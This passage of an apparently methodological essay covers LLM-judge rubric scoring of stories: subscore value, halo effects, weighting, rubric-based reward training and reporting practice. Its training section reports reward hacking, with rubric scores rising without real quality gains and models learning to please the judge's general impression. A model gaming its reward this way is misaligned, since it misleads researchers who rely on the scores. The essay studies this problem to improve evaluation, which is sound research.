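Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer a shortcut:

value ratio = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × corrected correlation with the sum of the other dimensions

A ratio above 1 means the sub-score adds information. The corrected correlation with the other four dimensions is 0.94, which gives a ratio of 0.93. The full calculation gives 0.80/0.87, or 0.92. The shortcut led to the same decision as Haberman's test for all 12 sub-scores that Feinberg and Wainer checked. A ratio close to 1 may differ from 1 only by chance, and *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to test for this.

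If a sub-score fails, merging it with a similar one may help. In the example, averaging completeness and fluency raises reliability from 0.80 to 0.88. But the total predicts the merged quality better, at 0.92, because these two dimensions are no more strongly correlated with each other than with the other three. Merging is more likely to help with dimensions that form a distinct group.

Another option is to report a weighted average of the sub-score and the total. On the teachers' exam, the PRMSE for reading was 0.80 with the weighted average, 0.71 with the reading score alone and 0.72 with the total alone. If the judge has a strong halo effect, however, the weighted average will also reflect the judge's general impression.

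Haberman's test can't detect a halo effect, because it treats whatever the judge consistently reports as the true value. Suppose the invented judge with the strong general impression scored all five dimensions. The correlations would still be 0.72, but the reliability would be 0.93, because the impression recurs each time. The total's PRMSE would then be 0.80, so the completeness score would pass easily, although it would have failed for the judge with no halo effect. Yet the completeness score would account for 35 per cent of the variance in the story's actual completeness, and the total for only 12 per cent, so the sub-score adds information but is still a poor measure of completeness.

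### Strengths and weaknesses within one story

Two scores can correlate strongly across a set of stories and still differ widely for an individual story. If the scores follow bell curves and correlate at 0.72, about 18 per cent of stories will score at least one standard deviation higher on one dimension than on the other. At a correlation of 0.9, about 2.5 per cent will. An editor may need to know about such a gap, if it is real.

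A difference between two subscores is often noise. Sinharay and colleagues divided the maths and science questions from a teachers' exam into three similar short tests, each with ten questions per subject. On one test, 373 people scored 7 in science and 5 in maths. Only about half of them did better in science than in maths on each of the other two tests.

Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, propose testing judges directly on these differences. They used 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners, which 80 trained raters had scored on ten aspects and overall. They kept the 12 most consistent raters and combined their scores, adjusted for rater severity, into a reference score for each aspect.

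They first showed that a judge can appear to measure an aspect well just by reporting general quality. GPT-4.1's scores correlated at 0.85 with the reference scores for language complexity when they asked it to score complexity, and at 0.93 with the same reference scores when they asked it for an overall score instead. For willingness to communicate, the figures were 0.34 and 0.91.

Their profile approach removes general quality before making the comparison:

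1. Convert each score to the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that aspect.
2. Average the converted scores for each essay.
3. Subtract this average from the converted score for each aspect.
4. Call an aspect a strength or a weakness if the difference is unusually large, by at least one standard deviation of such differences.
5. Check whether the judge's scores identify the same strengths and weaknesses.

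Converting the scores matters because some dimensions have much higher averages than others. In Patil and colleagues' study, a Hindi story with 8 for both grammar and context awareness is 2.7 standard deviations below average on grammar but slightly above average on context awareness.

Bannò and colleagues measured success with an F-score, which combines how many of the judge's findings were correct with how many strengths or weaknesses it found. They gave more weight to being correct, since false feedback can mislead a learner. The averages over the ten aspects, out of 100, were:

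| Judge | Weaknesses | Strengths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.9 | 35.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| One human rater | 31.4 | 34.6 |

They conclude that models tend to find weaknesses better than a single human rater does, while people are better at finding strengths. The averages support this only weakly, because GPT-4.1 was the only model that beat the human rater on weaknesses, and Llama beat the rater on strengths. Two raters together did better than any model. The comparison also somewhat favours people, because the human rater was always one of the 12 behind the reference scores.

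It is hard to say how much better than chance the judges were. Their scores are all well above 12.2, the figure Bannò and colleagues give for chance, but each is the score at the best cut-off for that aspect. Even a useless judge would score above 12.2 if its cut-off were chosen this way.

The same method would suit story rubrics, with human readers providing the reference scores. But if the judge's impression affects creativity scores more than grammar scores, some of that effect will remain and look like a strength or a weakness.

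### Why weights make so little difference

Researchers who care most about creativity often give it extra weight in the overall score. This has little effect when the dimensions are strongly correlated. Suppose a rubric has five dimensions with equal variance, every pair correlates at r, and one dimension gets three times the weight of the others. The correlation between the weighted and unweighted totals is:

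7√(1 + 4r) / √[5(13 + 36r)]

The 7 is the sum of the weights, and the 13 is the sum of their squares.

| Correlation between dimensions | Correlation between the two totals | Pairs of stories in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 83% |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 95% |
| 0.95 | 0.998 | 98% |

The last column assumes that the totals are normally distributed. When the dimensions correlate at 0.7 with each other, tripling creativity's weight only lowers grammar's correlation with the total from 0.87 to 0.84.

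Leaderboards rank models by their average scores, which usually correlate more strongly than scores for single stories. Giving creativity extra weight may therefore change the ranking only by swapping a few models with similar totals. Averaging over many stories reduces the noise in the creativity score, but it also reduces the noise in the total, so it doesn't necessarily make the creativity score worth reporting. Sinharay and colleagues therefore advise repeating the test on the averages.

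Weights can matter a great deal when one dimension rises as the others fall. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from EQ-Bench Longform, a 12-dimension rubric for long stories. The rubric's official formula gives five times the normal weight to avoiding forced poetry and metaphor, and also transforms that score. One of the paper's models had collapsed during training and wrote very poor stories, but it used hardly any metaphors. Under the official formula, it scored 41.9 and the model it was trained from scored 32.2. With equal weights and no transformation, they scored 26.0 and 42.6. Across 18 models, this change raised the correlation between EQ-Bench Longform and the paper's own rubric from 0.72 to 0.93.

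A judge may also be better at recognising fluent stories than creative ones. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) had models pick the preferred story from four. Nine of the 13 existing models were more accurate when the preferred story stood out most for its fluency than when it stood out most for its creativity. GPT-4o picked correctly 73.3 per cent of the time for fluency and 63.7 per cent for creativity. Xia and colleagues used other language models' sub-scores to decide which dimension most distinguished each preferred story, so a halo effect in those scores could have put some stories in the wrong group.

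### Training a model on rubric scores

Researchers also use rubric scores to train models to write. In a common method, the model writes several stories for one prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes stories like the higher-scoring ones more likely. This requires a single number for each story, called the reward. In *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026), for example, the reward is the sum of the dimension scores divided by the highest possible sum.

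When the dimensions are strongly correlated, training a model on the sum of their scores may be much like training it on a single score. Suppose five scores correlate at 0.7 because 70 per cent of the variance in each comes from something they all share. The shared part then accounts for 92 per cent of the variance in their sum. The part specific to creativity, including noise, accounts for less than 2 per cent, and tripling the weight of creativity raises this to only 7 per cent. Training should improve the stories in many ways if the shared part is real quality, but if it is the judge's general impression, the model will learn to write whatever improves that impression.

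The correlation that matters here is the one among stories the same model wrote for the same prompt, because training compares those stories with one another. The correlation in a mixed set could be quite different.

Rajendhran and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model on the sum of 16 dimension scores, plus an open-ended bonus and penalty. They had noticed that models trained on the positive dimensions wrote purple prose, so they added a penalty for overwrought language. The trained model improved on most dimensions, but less clearly on overwrought language. When GPT-5.4 judged the stories on EQ-Bench Longform, the sum of the positive scores rose from 61.1 to 78.8 out of 120. The score for forced poetry, where lower is better, fell only from 17.4 to 16.3 out of 20.

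Two human raters preferred the trained model to the original in 67.5 per cent of comparisons, counting ties as half, but they also found its language heavy and sometimes confusing. We would expect broad gains like these from either real dependence or a halo effect, so they don't show that the 16 scores acted as separate goals.

There are several ways to limit the problem:

- Zhao and colleagues merge overlapping criteria before training, because a quality that appears twice gets extra weight. A language model proposes 15 to 20 dimensions and then reduces them to between five and eight. This removes double counting but doesn't guarantee that the judge will keep the remaining dimensions apart.
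- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training with a random selection of criteria left out each time, and dropping related criteria together. If three criteria repeat the same requirement and each has a 30 per cent chance of being dropped, all three disappear less than 3 per cent of the time. Dropping them as a group removes the requirement 30 per cent of the time.
- *RLMR* (2025) combines a model that judges writing quality with a separate checker for requirements such as length and format. A story that charms the quality judge can't earn extra points from the checker in this way.

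*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats the criteria as evidence about a single quality and estimates that quality from the whole pattern of verdicts. This is sensible if the criteria measure one thing, but then we can't claim that the reward encourages creativity in particular.

More criteria can add information. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a study of multimodal generation, going from one criterion to five raised a judge's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, but going from one to 20 raised it by 4.6.

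Whatever the rubric, the researcher should also evaluate the trained model without it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that rubric scores can rise without a matching gain in independently judged quality. In the rubrics it examines, 90.2 per cent of the weight rewards an answer for containing something, which may encourage longer answers with more errors. Rubrics can also miss a story's strengths because, as Zou and Xu point out, a good story may succeed in ways the rubric's designer never anticipated. An open-ended bonus like the one in *POLARIS* partly addresses this problem, though the judge's general impression could easily affect the bonus.

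### What to report

Readers can judge what rubric scores mean only if they know how the researcher obtained them. A report should include:

- the full prompt, with the definitions and the scale, the exact version of the judge, and the source of any overall score
- whether the judge scored the dimensions jointly or separately, and in what order
- the average and standard deviation for each dimension, and the share of stories with the most common score
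- the reliability of each score, and whether it comes from repeated runs, different prompts or different judges
- the correlations between all pairs of dimensions, both across single stories and across the models' averages
- at least one edit test, with its effect on every dimension.

If the report compares totals, it should also show which dimensions produced the difference. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) found that essays by language models scored 18.35 points higher out of 100 than essays by Korean students. Spelling and an appropriate register accounted for 44.7 per cent of the gap, and nearly all the models' essays got full marks for both. The students had the highest average for creative content. The reliability of the three readers' average was 0.82 for the total but only 0.41 for creative content, so neither the total nor the creativity score alone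 would have given a fair picture. There were only six student essays, and the readers had helped to design the rubric after learning who had written an earlier set of essays, so the size of the gap may not hold elsewhere.

Most of this information is easy to provide. Patil and colleagues could calculate the eleven missing correlations for each language from scores they already have. An edit test could use two versions of each of 40 stories and score five dimensions in separate requests. That makes 400 requests, which would cost less than $2 at the average price in *LLM Judges as Raters*.
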